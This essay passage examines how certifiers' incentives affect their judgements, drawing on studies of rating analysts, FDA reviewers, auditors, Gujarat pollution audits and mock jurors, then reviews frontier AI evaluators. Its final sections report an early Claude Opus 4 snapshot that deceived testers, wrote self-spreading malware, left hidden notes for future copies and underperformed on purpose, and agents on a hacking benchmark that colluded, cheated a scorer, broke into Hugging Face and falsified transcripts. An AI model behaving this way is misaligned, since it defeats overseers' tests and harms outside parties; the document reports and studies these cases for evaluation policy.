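Regulatory capture through careers is hard to observe because nobody records which decisions were favours. Economists therefore look for certifiers who treat a future employer better than other clients. Since 2010, American rating agencies have had to disclose when an analyst leaves for an organisation whose ratings the analyst worked on. In *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia used these disclosures to compare the analysts' ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same companies.

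The study found that analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers before changing jobs, but not those of the other companies they covered. Market measures of the future employers' credit quality indicated that the analysts' ratings of them became less informative. This makes it less likely that the analysts simply gave high ratings to companies they had good reason to admire and wanted to join. The study leaves out analysts who inflated a company's rating but were never hired by it.

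Kempf (2019), in *The Job Rating Game*, found a more favourable side to the same career path. The study followed 245 Moody's analysts who issued 24,406 ratings of mortgage and similar securities between 2000 and 2009. Of these, 27 per cent later joined a prestigious investment bank that sold securities rated by Moody's. Kempf measured analysts' accuracy by how far a separate team at Moody's later corrected their ratings, and by investors' losses. Analysts whose accuracy was one standard deviation above average, or better than roughly five in six of their peers, were 78 per cent more likely to get one of these jobs.

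The banks might just have hired analysts who were already good. To separate talent from effort, Kempf looked at how the same analyst's work changed when banks were hiring more, or when colleagues who had joined Moody's in the same year left for banks. A one-standard-deviation rise in an analyst's chance of being hired improved accuracy by 38 to 44 per cent. The prospect of a better job therefore seems to have made analysts work harder.

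Kempf also found some signs of capture. Optimism about a particular bank's deals made that bank more likely to hire an analyst, though general optimism did not help analysts find a job. According to ProMarket, analysts rated their future employers' securities less accurately in their last year at Moody's, which fits the findings of Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia. Analysts may have built a reputation for skill over several years, then favoured a future employer shortly before leaving. Kempf concluded that a ban limited to moves to organisations an analyst had recently rated would do less damage than a general ban.

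Kempf compared analysts within one agency, all of whom worked with models that underestimated the chance of a national fall in house prices. An analyst could therefore be more accurate than colleagues and still be much too optimistic. This gap in the evidence matters for AI because job prospects may encourage evaluators to do the accepted work well without giving them any reason to question the method they share.

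Evidence about the FDA is more limited. Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad, who later ran the centre that oversees Elevidys, studied 55 reviewers of cancer and blood drugs who worked at the agency between 2001 and 2010. KFF Health News' *When Drug Reviewers Leave The FDA, They Often Work For Pharma* reports that 26 had left and that 15 of those later worked or consulted for the drug industry. The Hospitalist noted that the true number may be higher because Bien and Prasad could not trace every reviewer's next job.

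This count shows that many reviewers had a possible motive for leniency, but not that any of them acted on it. Bien and Prasad did not compare the decisions of reviewers who joined industry with those of reviewers who stayed. They also could not include the reviewers who worked on refused applications, because the FDA keeps the documents on refusals secret. Joshua Sharfstein, a former deputy head of the agency, argued that so many people check each decision that one reviewer could hardly do anything improper unnoticed. His argument is reasonable for favours by a single reviewer, but weaker if most of the people checking hope for similar jobs.

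Financial ties among the FDA's outside advisers are also common. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* mentions an investigation which found that 66 of 107 physicians who had advised on drug approvals had received payments from drug companies. But Forrest and colleagues describe two studies that found no effect of such ties on decisions, though both could have missed a small one. One, of 82 meetings about cancer drugs, found no significant link between advisers' conflicts of interest and either their votes or the FDA's approvals. The other, of 376 meetings, found that such conflicts did not predict whether the FDA would follow its advisers.

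### Approvals just before a deadline

Deadlines can also put pressure on certifiers. In March 2008 Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported that drugs the FDA approved just before its review deadlines were more likely to have serious safety problems later. The FDA said it could not reproduce their figures. Carpenter then corrected some mistakes but pointed to errors in the agency's records, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

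Carpenter's revised figures, reported in Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds*, cover drugs approved between 1993 and 2005. Of the 88 approved near a deadline, 15 per cent later received the FDA's strongest warning or left the market, compared with 5 per cent of the other 226. These percentages represent only about 13 and 11 drugs, so reclassifying a few could noticeably change the threefold difference. An FDA official had objected that the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline (Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*). Carpenter's revised count put only 28 per cent of approvals near the deadline, which suggests that the two sides were classifying approvals differently.

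A larger problem is that difficult reviews take longer. If a drug's data are worrying, its review may run up to the deadline, and the drug may later cause harm for the same reason. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) addressed part of this by studying approvals from 1950 to 2008, starting long before the deadlines existed. Approvals piled up in the two months before a deadline, especially after the 1992 law introduced the current system, and these approvals again had more safety problems. The pile-up is good evidence that deadlines change when reviewers decide, but the evidence that deadlines make them approve dangerous drugs is weaker and comes largely from the same research group.

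### Greater exposure to lawsuits

American auditors have to prove due diligence if investors sue over a share-offering document, but investors who sue over ordinary annual accounts usually have to prove that the auditor knowingly or recklessly deceived them. *Litigation Risk, Audit Quality, and Audit Fees* (Venkataraman, Weber and Willenborg, 2008) compared audits of the same companies under both rules, before and after they first sold shares to the public.

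Accruals are the part of a company's profit that depends on estimates rather than on cash already received or paid. Managers who want to exaggerate profits often inflate them. In the study, accruals were lower in the accounts that auditors approved before the share sale than in later accounts, and auditors charged more for the riskier work. This suggests that auditors who faced greater liability insisted on more cautious accounts and passed on some of the cost.

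The comparison has the advantage of following the same companies, but going public changes a company in many ways. Its managers and the banks selling its shares also face stricter liability for the offering document, so some of the caution may have been theirs. Lower accruals suggest a better audit but don't prove it, since reported profits can be too low as well as too high.

Anantharaman, Pittman and Wans (2016) instead compared auditors across American states, which differ in how many outsiders can sue a careless auditor. When a financially troubled client was based in a state with greater liability, its auditor was more likely to warn that the client might not survive. States also differ in other ways that could affect this result, but the study on share sales has different weaknesses and also found that liability makes auditors more cautious.

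*Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) compared corporate bond ratings before and after the act became law in July 2010 and found that they did not become more accurate. The odds that a bond would receive a speculative rating rose by a factor of 1.19, which would turn a 40 per cent chance into about 44 per cent. The agencies issued more false warnings, and investors reacted less to downgrades, apparently because they found the downgrades less informative.

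This is close to the excessive caution that Calfee and Craswell described. A rating agency may face a lawsuit after a default if its rating was too optimistic, but rarely faces one for being too pessimistic. The agencies therefore had a reason to lower ratings even without new information about the company. The effect was stronger in industries where Fitch had a small share and S&P and Moody's had more reputation to protect.

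It is hard to tell how much of this change came from liability. Dodd-Frank followed a financial crisis that had already damaged the agencies' reputations, and its rule on consent to publishing ratings stalled immediately. The measure of false warnings is also strict, because it counts a speculative rating as false if the company does not default within a year. Most such companies don't, even when the rating is right. *The Financial Crisis and Corporate Credit Ratings* (deHaan, 2017) found that ratings performed better after the crisis, although investors relied on them less. The studies of auditors mostly measured caution, so they cannot rule out that liability produced false warnings among auditors too.

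### Being open to inspection

Foreign companies that sell shares in the United States must use an auditor registered with the PCAOB, but some governments refused to let the board's inspectors in. China refused until 2022. As a result, only some of the foreign auditors who signed accounts for American investors could be inspected. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, compared those who could be inspected with those who could not.

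Auditors whom the board could inspect gave more warnings that a client might fail and reported more serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls than auditors it could not inspect. Their clients' accounts also showed fewer signs of manipulated profits. Lamoreaux found no such differences before inspections began, which makes it less likely that auditors in the countries that allowed inspection had always been better. Those countries may still have been strengthening their own regulation at the same time. The finding is useful for AI because the possibility of inspection alone seems to have improved the audits.

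Inspection can also work by driving weak firms out. DeFond and Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 small auditors stopped auditing public companies after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. These auditors were of lower quality than those that stayed, as measured partly by their failure to comply with the new board's rules. The auditors that replaced them were more likely to warn that a client might not survive. The act changed many things at once, so inspection was probably not the only reason for the departures. AI evaluation has far fewer firms, so it might not benefit in the same way from losing some.

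*Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2017) examines how audit firms responded to inspectors' findings on internal control audits, which test whether a company's own checks would catch errors in its accounts. When inspectors reported more faults in a firm's internal control audits, the firm later failed more clients' controls. It failed more of those whose accounts contained errors at the time, so it was not just being harsher to everyone. This is better evidence of accuracy than a count of warnings. The firms also charged higher fees, which suggests they were doing more work.

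Publishing inspection results seems to have had little additional effect. Lennox and Pittman (2010) found that companies did not appear to treat the board's early inspection reports as a useful sign of an auditor's quality. The board keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes them within a year, so clients saw only some of the board's criticisms. Inspection apparently changed auditors' behaviour mainly because they had to answer to the inspector, and much less because they feared losing clients.

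### What the studies can say about rare disasters

The findings are most consistent on strictness. Certifiers tend to be more lenient when the client pays or could leave, or when they hope to work for it, and more cautious when they face lawsuits or inspections. The main exception is the disputed effect of Fitch's growth. The findings on accuracy are much less consistent. Issuer-paid ratings may have become better predictors, ambitious analysts made fewer errors, and rating agencies that feared lawsuits may have become stricter without learning more. Inspection has the best record on both strictness and accuracy, but most of the evidence comes from a single profession with detailed written standards.

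None of these studies counts disasters, because there are too few to compare. Even serious failures short of disaster are uncommon. *How safe are new drugs?* cites an American count in which 16 of 548 new drugs (2.9 per cent) had left the market. Suppose one way of organising AI evaluation leads to a catastrophe after one in 1,000 approvals, and another after two in 1,000. If evaluators approved 500 models under the worse arrangement, there would be a 37 per cent chance of no catastrophe. Researchers would need about 23,500 approvals under each arrangement to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance.

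Researchers therefore study more frequent events, such as an inflated rating or a missing warning, and hope that whatever reduces these also reduces disasters. This is plausible if both have the same cause, as when an auditor who skips checks misses both small errors and large frauds. It is less plausible if every certifier makes the same mistake, as the rating agencies did about house prices, because comparing certifiers cannot reveal an error that all of them make.

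Research on official approvals is also sparse. Forrest and colleagues searched for studies of how factors other than clinical evidence influence FDA approvals, and found only 15 published between 1990 and 2025. Two research programmes produced more than half of them, and ten of the 15 mainly measured how quickly the agency decided.

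## Experiments with auditors and mock jurors

Economists who compare lenient garages with strict ones have to ask whether the two groups also differed in some other way. Experimenters can avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to work under different rules. That is hard to arrange with working certifiers, but the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat agreed to it in 2009.

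### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 many of Gujarat's most polluting factories have had to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the factory and the regulator. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify it for a false report. Even so, many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper one at a textile plant, the most common kind, would have cost about 40,000.

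Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year trial with the regulator, covering 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They put a random half of the plants under a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.
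- Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the trial, the researchers also repeated readings at some of these plants, without warning, to find out how truthfully the auditors had reported.

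Under the old system, about 29 per cent of auditors' readings across all pollutants falsely showed that a plant complied with the legal limit. For dust particles in chimney gas, auditors put 73 per cent of plants just inside the limit, at between 75 and 100 per cent of it, but repeat readings put only 19 per cent there. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants were over the limit, when the true figure was 59 per cent.

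The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, to roughly one reading in 20. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants under the new one, so the trial changed how auditors behaved and did not simply attract the honest ones.

Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations six months after the last audits. The estimate falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if a few extreme readings are given less weight. The dirtiest plants made almost all of the reductions, mainly in water pollution, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator reserved its severest penalties mostly for extreme violations. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in less than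 10 per cent of cases where a plant was only slightly over. Honest reports reduced pollution because the regulator could act on them and plants knew when it would. An AI evaluator's honest reports would achieve less if nobody had the power to delay the model's deployment.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together because the sample was too small to test each one separately. They also thought that some of the changes would fail on their own. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in work. Without repeat readings, auditors could easily have taken the higher pay and skipped proper measurement, which added about 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs when the new system raised the average payment by only 21,000.

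Auditors under the new system reported more pollution even before the accuracy bonus began, so the bonus cannot explain the whole effect. When it began, their reported readings jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation, while readings under the old system showed no such jump. This suggests that the bonus helped too, but the researchers did not assign it at random, and something else may have changed for the same plants that season.

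The trial is the best evidence that changing who chooses, pays and checks a certifier can make its reports more truthful. But it lasted only two years, and with more time the auditors might have learned to collude with the people checking them. It also depended on pollution readings having a correct value that another engineer could measure with the same instruments ten days later. A second team could rerun an AI evaluator's tests and catch fabricated or mistaken results, but it would miss a dangerous ability that neither team knew how to elicit.

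### How a client changes an auditor's judgement

An auditor who makes up a pollution reading presumably knows it, but AI evaluators more often have to decide what an unclear result means, and a client may influence that decision without anyone lying. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argued in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. If so, threats of punishment will do little, because they do not think they are doing anything wrong.

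Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested this in three experiments. In the first, 139 auditors at one of the four largest American accounting firms read five invented cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half were told that the company had hired them, and half that they worked for an outside investor. Those told the company had hired them approved its accounting 29 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for the others.

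The gap is modest, but it came from a few words on a questionnaire, with no real client and no fee. These auditors also had unusual reasons to be strict. They had all recently come from Arthur Andersen after its conviction, and some worried that its fate would reflect badly on them. The consent form they signed was also titled "Auditor independence and bias". A real client would probably have more influence than an imaginary one, though a real audit firm would also have colleagues review the decision.

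Each of the other two experiments used 112 members of the public, in groups of four. One person played the buyer of a fictional company, another the seller, and each had an adviser. All four read the same facts. After advising their clients, the advisers gave the researchers a private estimate of what the company was worth. They earned an extra $3 if it came within $3 million of the $14 million value set by eight professors of accounting and finance. The clients never saw these estimates, so the advisers had nothing to gain by slanting them.

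The advisers slanted their valuations anyway. In the first of these experiments, sellers' advisers valued the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. The advisers knew that their role had affected their estimates, but not by how much. Buyers' advisers thought it had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but those estimates were $4.2 million below the professors'. In the last experiment, 57 per cent of advisers bet that they were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25 per cent were.

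Moore and colleagues also varied how they paid the advisers. Some received a flat fee, some a share of the client's gains, and some the prospect of more work from the client. The advisers' private estimates were biased under all three schemes, with no clear difference between the schemes. This is tentative evidence that a flat fee from a neutral source would not make an AI evaluator impartial if the evaluator still worked closely with the developer. Only 56 advisers took part in this comparison, so it could have missed a sizeable effect, and $3 gave them little reason to think hard.

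The Gujarat trial seems to conflict with these findings, since changing the incentives there made auditors much more accurate. This is most likely because the tasks differed. Money and inspection can determine whether an auditor takes a measurement at all, while loyalty to a client affects how people interpret ambiguous evidence. AI evaluators do both kinds of work. Running all forty hacking tests in a contract is like measuring dust, and deciding whether to report a near miss on one of them is like valuing the company. For the second task, a separate reviewer who has never dealt with the developer may help more than changing how the evaluator is paid.

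### Answering for the method or for the result

An overseer can ask evaluators to justify how they reached a verdict, or can judge them by whether the verdict was right. Psychologists call these process accountability and outcome accountability. Strict liability is a form of outcome accountability, because taking care is no defence. The procedural-compliance defence assumes process accountability, since the certifier asks to be judged on the steps it took.

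Early experiments favoured process accountability. In 1996 Siegel-Jacobs and Yates asked people to judge other people's attitudes. Those who had to answer for their procedure judged better than those who had to answer for their results. The researchers compared demanding results to shouting "get a hit" to a baseball batter, who already wants to hit the ball and needs to know how.

Later results were more mixed. De Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, ran three studies in which people made predictions from several clues. Process accountability helped when each clue counted separately, but not when the clues mattered in combination. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017) state their finding in their title, *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*.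 An AI evaluator's task is more like predicting from clues that matter in combination, because a model's skill at writing code may be harmless until the model can also plan a long attack and recover from mistakes.

*The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (2022) pooled nine experiments with 1,080 participants and found no overall difference between outcome and process accountability. (It left out Siegel-Jacobs and Yates, whose article lacked the necessary figures.) When the reviewers divided the experiments by difficulty, outcome accountability did better on complex tasks by about half a standard deviation, and process accountability did better on simple ones by about a whole one. This pattern is not reliable enough to use as a rule, because only three experiments counted as simple and results still varied widely within each group. The difficulty ratings are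 also open to question. Two doctoral students in nursing made them, and they gave the lowest possible difficulty score to inventing ideas for new products, a task many people would call hard.

The largest of the nine experiments, by Chang and colleagues, is the closest to an evaluator's work. It was part of a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency sponsored in 2014 and 2015. Over ten months, 1,850 volunteers could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether doctors would confirm a case of Ebola in the European Union by a certain date. All of them received the same training in good forecasting practice. The researchers scored one group on accuracy alone. They scored a second group on process, which combined habits that had been associated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often, with other forecasters' ratings of their written reasoning.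 They scored a third group half on accuracy and half on process.

The researchers averaged each group's forecasts and measured the error on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2. The outcome group scored 0.28, the mixed group 0.30 and the process group 0.33. The differences between individual forecasters were smaller, but the outcome group's lead grew during the season. Forecasters who answered only for their process had more reason to follow the recommended practices but were still less accurate, perhaps because they had less reason to notice when those practices stopped working.

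The process group's explanations were more persuasive. Readers changed their forecasts 10.6 per cent of the time after seeing one, compared with 8.2 per cent for the outcome group's. But when readers changed a forecast, the process group's explanations improved it no more than the others did. A regulator that judges AI evaluators by how well they justify their reports might therefore get reports that are more convincing but no more accurate.

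Forecasters in the tournament's outcome group received an accuracy score whenever a question they had answered closed, about three times a month on average. An evaluator that approves an AI model may instead wait years to learn whether it was right, or never find out. A model that causes no known harm may have been safe, avoided harm by luck, or been misused in ways that nobody traced. Outcome accountability can therefore still be used to punish evaluators, but they can learn little from it.

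An overseer could create some test cases to which it already knows the right answer. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme by Rahman in which an overseer secretly changes the thing under inspection and checks whether the inspector reports the change. For AI, this could mean giving evaluators a model that its developer had trained to conceal a known dangerous ability. Evaluators who failed to find it would learn something about their methods, but only for the kinds of danger someone had thought to plant.

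*Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (2015) points out that most accountability systems combine the two. The tournament offers some support for combining them, since the mixed group was nearly as accurate as the outcome group and nearly as persuasive as the process group.

### What mock jurors make of following the rules

Judges have held that following a profession's rules is strong but not conclusive evidence of care. But in an American trial, a jury often decides whether the certifier was careless. To study how jurors might decide, accounting researchers have given volunteers a summary of an invented case and asked them for a verdict.

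Kadous and Mercer (2012), in *Can Reporting Norms Create a Safe Harbor?*, used 749 mock jurors to compare precise accounting standards with imprecise ones. A precise standard sets a definite test, such as the 3 per cent rule for Enron's separate companies, while an imprecise one states a principle and leaves accountants to apply it. They also varied how aggressively the client had reported its finances and how other companies in the industry reported theirs.

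When the client's accounting was aggressive enough to violate the precise standard, jurors found against the auditor less often if the standard was imprecise, especially if the rest of the industry reported the same way. When the accounting was milder and met the precise standard, jurors were harsher under the imprecise one, but only if the client had been more aggressive than its industry. Jurors seem to have relied on industry practice when the standard gave them no definite rule. Kadous and Mercer concluded that following industry practice appears to give auditors a safe harbour from negligence verdicts when standards are imprecise.

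Auditors have often feared the opposite, that vague standards would let juries second-guess them. *Are Juries More Likely to Second-Guess Auditors under Imprecise Accounting Standards?* tested that fear in another experiment, which supported it only in part. Under an imprecise standard, jurors second-guessed auditors more when the client's accounts were conservative. When the accounts were aggressive, jurors second-guessed auditors less and were, if anything, too lenient. An imprecise standard may therefore give the least protection to auditors who approve conservative accounts, though they deserve it most.

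A precise rule may also protect auditors. Gimbar, Hansen and Ozlanski (2016), in *The Effects of Critical Audit Matter Paragraphs and Accounting Standard Precision*, argue that jurors are less inclined to blame an auditor under such a rule because they see it as limiting the auditor's control over what the accounts show. The evaluator with forty tests in its contract could make the same argument, if the jury accepted that someone else had chosen the tests.

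Most standards in AI evaluation are imprecise, so jurors would probably ask what other evaluators do. That would help a firm that ran the usual tests, even if those tests were too short. Learned Hand rejected this kind of excuse from the tug owners who had no radios. These experiments tested only jurors, so they cannot show whether judges would be stricter on the same facts. The comparison with AI is also loose, because the study looked at industry habits in how companies reported their finances, not in how auditors checked them.

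### Judging an approval after the disaster

Jurors also know the outcome of the approval, which the certifier did not know when making it. People who know that an event happened tend to overestimate how foreseeable it was, which is called hindsight bias. They may also judge a decision more harshly because it turned out badly, even if they think nobody could have foreseen the result. Since nobody sues over an approval that caused no harm, every jury in a case about a false approval is exposed to both effects.

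Negligence law is meant to judge a certifier's work against a standard of care that does not depend on what happened later. *The effects of audit quality and consequence severity on juror evaluations* (Kadous, 2000) found, in an experiment with mock jurors, that knowing the consequences of a failed audit can change the standard jurors apply. Jurors could therefore hold two auditors who did identical work to different standards because one client's collapse was worse.

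The standard of care that jurors set can also depend on how much work the auditor did. In *Malleable Standards of Care Required by Jurors When Assessing Auditor Negligence*, Maksymov and Nelson (2017) ran four experiments on how jurors set this standard. The first varied the size of the sample the auditor had tested. Jurors seem to have used the auditor's effort as a starting point for deciding how much effort was enough. If jurors treat AI evaluators the same way, a firm that runs extra tests may get less credit for them than it expects, because the tests also raise the standard jurors apply.

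After an AI disaster, the severity of the harm would push jurors to apply a higher standard, while proof that every other evaluator ran the same tests would push them towards leniency. AI might also make hindsight bias worse. Once a criminal has used a model to break into a hospital, the method is public and looks obvious, but before release it was one of thousands that a tester might have tried.

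Harsher juries would not necessarily deter a small evaluator. The firm with $20 million in the earlier example expected a false approval to cost it $100,000. If the disaster affected jurors so much that the firm was certain to lose in court, the expected cost would double to $200,000, still far less than the $12 million gain. Hindsight would mainly affect firms with enough money to pay, including those that had done good work.

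Mock trials leave out much of a real trial. The volunteers read a short summary instead of hearing weeks of evidence, and no one loses money because of their verdict. Most real disputes over audits settle before reaching a jury. But lawyers base their offers largely on what they expect a jury to do, so jurors' habits can affect settlement amounts too.

Certifiers may not anticipate any of this when they decide how carefully to work. In *Why Auditors Need to Think Like Litigators for Risk Management*, Peecher and Zhou (2025) report that auditors systematically underestimate their risk of litigation because they do not understand everything that affects it, and that following all the standards does not remove the risk. In the economic models, a certifier knows its chance of losing in court. If an evaluator believes that completing the checklist protects it from lawsuits, it will act as though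 that chance were close to zero, and the threat of a lawsuit will not persuade it to run tests beyond the checklist.

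## The record of frontier AI evaluators so far

The record of frontier AI evaluators is short. METR, one of the oldest private evaluators, became a separate nonprofit only in December 2023. Most of the record comes from evaluators' own reports and from system cards, in which developers describe how they tested a model. Neither source is neutral, but they are detailed enough to show the terms on which evaluators work and what happened in two cases, one in which an evaluator opposed a release and another in which outsiders investigated an attack by AI agents.

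### Who pays, who chooses and who edits

METR is funded mainly by donations. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from frontier developers' employees. It is also well funded, with about $71 million in new commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*. But developers give it free use of their models, which its founder, Beth Barnes, listed among METR's conflicting incentives in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*. At the time, METR still accepted some donations from developers' staff.

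Developers still decide whether METR sees an unreleased model, and on what terms. For its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final model, a version without guardrails, the model's raw written reasoning and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire. In return, METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff "required review and approval of this post". METR deserves credit for disclosing this at the top of the page, but readers cannot tell whether the approval changed anything. METR also warned that its measurement of the model's abilities depended heavily on how it chose to handle the results.

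METR relies partly on what developers tell it, as the FAA and Andersen relied on what their clients told them. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI filled in an "assurance checklist", and the answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). A written checklist at least creates a record, so if an answer proved false, it would be clearer who had misled whom.

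METR also reviews the risk reports that developers write about their own models. Anthropic showed it an unredacted report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its developer's work. METR's *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 review* (2026) covers two versions of the report, dated 11 February and 3 March. When METR published the review, it expected Anthropic to update the public version to match the March one, and promised a new review if any differences affected its opinion. Readers therefore had METR's opinion of the March version before they could read it.

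Evaluators have had deeper access for some tasks. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal AI agents. In October it reported a similar exercise at OpenAI, carried out with someone from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The testers found new weaknesses both times, which is good evidence that outsiders notice things a developer's staff miss.

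Secrecy can lower the quality of evaluations. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) limits knowledge of an unreleased model to the researchers directly involved, who refer to it by a codename. Few colleagues can then challenge a doubtful judgement before publication. But developers have reason to be careful. In 2026, attackers stole a key METR used to access public models and later probed METR's systems, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

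Apollo Research, a private evaluator in London that specialises in deception by AI models, tested Claude Opus 4 under a contract with Anthropic. Taxpayers fund the two main government institutes. One of them, Britain's AI Security Institute, gives no warranty and does not declare any system safe. It also donates to METR and works with it, so the two organisations' opinions are not entirely independent.

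The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department and began as the US AI Safety Institute. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to share models with it before release. That autumn, it and the British institute tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They called their findings preliminary and said that more time and resources might have changed them. CAISI needs no permission to test models that anyone can download, and in 2025 it tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the results as proof of American dominance. The results may well have been right, but a government evaluator works for politicians who care which country's models win.

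### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, Anthropic gave Apollo an early snapshot of the model, saved before training had finished, and asked whether the model was able and willing to commit sabotage. Apollo placed the model in invented situations, mostly with instructions to pursue some goal "at any cost", and watched what it did.

Anthropic printed Apollo's summary of its findings in the system card. Apollo found that the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied. The snapshot tried to write self-spreading malware, forged legal documents and left hidden notes for future copies of itself. It sometimes kept up a deception when testers questioned it. It could also underperform on purpose if it learned that it would be withdrawn for doing well.

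Apollo thought that these schemes would probably have failed in practice and that the snapshot was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Still, it wrote that the model "schemes and deceives at such high rates that we advise against deploying this model". The advice covered use inside Anthropic as well as public release.

Anthropic accepted most of this. Its own staff had seen similar behaviour, and it called the increase over its previous model highly concerning. It attributed most of the problem to the snapshot's readiness to obey harmful instructions from whoever set it up. While investigating, Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out the only training dataset of its kind that contained such instructions. It did not think this was the only cause, so it changed the model's training in several ways before release.

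Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model, and instead ran its own tests on similar situations. It concluded that the model now behaved roughly like others on the market. One commenter on *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, found it strange that Anthropic hired Apollo, received that advice and did not hire it again for the final version. *Notes on Claude 4 system card* raises the worry that a large defect in an early snapshot can hide smaller ones, because testers may blame the known defect for behaviour with another cause. If so, fixing the large defect would leave the others in place, and only a second round of tests would find them.

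It is hard to tell how much difference Apollo made, since Anthropic already knew about the problem. Anthropic published Apollo's advice when it could have left it out. But the advice was not binding, and Anthropic itself decided that its fix had worked. As with MCAS, the released version differed from the one originally assessed, although Anthropic had at least been trying to make its model safer.

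Nobody can now show whether Apollo's advice was right. The snapshot was never released to the public, so there is no record of harm or safe use to check the warning against.

### The Hugging Face inquiry

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. Each AI agent had to break into a program through one particular flaw and retrieve a hidden "flag". The agents were supposed to work alone, but hundreds of them communicated with each other and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data, and found evidence that its agents were responsible only on 20 July.

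OpenAI then let in three outside investigators for six days over three visits. Two were from METR, and one was from Redwood Research, working under contract to METR. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

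The attack began as an attempt to cheat on a test. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw, and agents given impossible tasks looked for another way to pass. They quickly worked out how to produce the flags. But they believed the automatic scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had not included such a check, so the agents could have passed without the attack.

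Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent soon took part. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but thought it would help the group. Agents had falsified entries in at least 7 per cent of the transcripts, though as far as the investigators could tell, these falsifications were all small trials.

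OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on seven questions, which mostly concerned what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether ExploitGym itself had contributed. The inquiry did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or how good OpenAI's safeguards and internal investigation were. It also covered events only up to 13 July, although agents later compromised OpenAI's own systems. The investigators could not question the main model, because OpenAI had shut it down and barred even its own researchers from using it.

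Within those limits, the investigators worked carefully. On their first visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out the gaps, and OpenAI invited them back to examine 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler and broader search. To check that these were reasonably complete, they took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity. A similar cross-check would have exposed PIP's fraud.

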